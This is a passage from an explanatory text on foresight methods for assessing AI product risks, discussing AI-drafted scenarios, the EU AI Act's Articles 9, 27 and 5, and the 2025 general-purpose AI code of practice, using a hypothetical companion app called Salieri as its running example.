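AI can also draft scenarios. MIT Sloan Management Review (2026) suggests feeding the highlights of a scenario workshop into a generative AI tool and redrafting until the scenarios are distinct. For the Hotel and the Cabin, this would save a writer some days. Workshop participants should still choose the uncertainties, because a polished story can hide the fact that nobody discussed its assumptions.

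*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs (2026)* points out a limit of checking AI's judgement against that of experts. It cites a study in which language models' ratings of start-up pitches had a 52% correlation with venture capitalists' ratings. Without knowing which start-ups succeeded, nobody can tell whether the models and the investors were right or shared the same biases. Salieri's developers would face the same problem if an AI agreed with their panel about dependence in 2030.

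### What the EU's rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out two kinds of assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. The first, in Article 9, applies to the companies that develop them. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must then take measures against the risks and repeat the process throughout the system's life, using data collected after release. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

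Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information for its users. This leaves out many of the later consequences that foresight teams look for. For example, if AI companions slowly change what teenagers expect of their friends, any single developer may be able to do little about it through design. A company could therefore comply fully without looking beyond direct consequences, the first ring of a Futures Wheel.

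Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems. They include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for this, which has the same weakness as other assessment questionnaires.

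Neither article names horizon scanning, Delphi, scenario planning or backcasting, so companies can choose their own way of finding foreseeable risks. A horizon scan or a small expert panel fits that task better than backcasting, which starts from a goal.

Salieri would probably not count as high-risk if it only exchanged text with users. If it inferred their moods from their voices, it would probably count as emotion recognition, which is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. In either case, Article 5 bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 doesn't prescribe an assessment, but developers who sell message credits to isolated teenagers need some idea of the likely harm to know whether they are breaking the law.

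The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to foresight. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for companies whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Signatories commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. These scenarios describe how a harm could come about, so they resemble what-if scenarios more than the contrasting futures of scenario planning.

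The code also suggests ways to gather information without testing the model, including forecasts of trends in computing power and algorithms, interviews with experts, expert panels and public consultation. Signatories also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and they may use surveys and combined forecasts to do this. A Delphi study could supply such an estimate, but these measures do not mention Delphi, horizon scanning or backcasting.

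Most companies that build a product on somebody else's model, as Salieri's developers may do, won't have these commitments. They could still copy the practice of writing a scenario for each serious risk, which takes an afternoon and makes a risk such as "emotional dependence" specific enough to act on.

A legal duty to address foreseeable risks can also discourage a company from looking for them. If Salieri's scan reports a danger and the developers ignore it, the report becomes evidence that they knew. But the duty covers whatever was reasonably foreseeable, so a company that avoided looking could still be responsible for a danger that competitors, researchers or its own users had already described. So a dated record of what the team searched, found and did in response is probably more useful to the company than no record.
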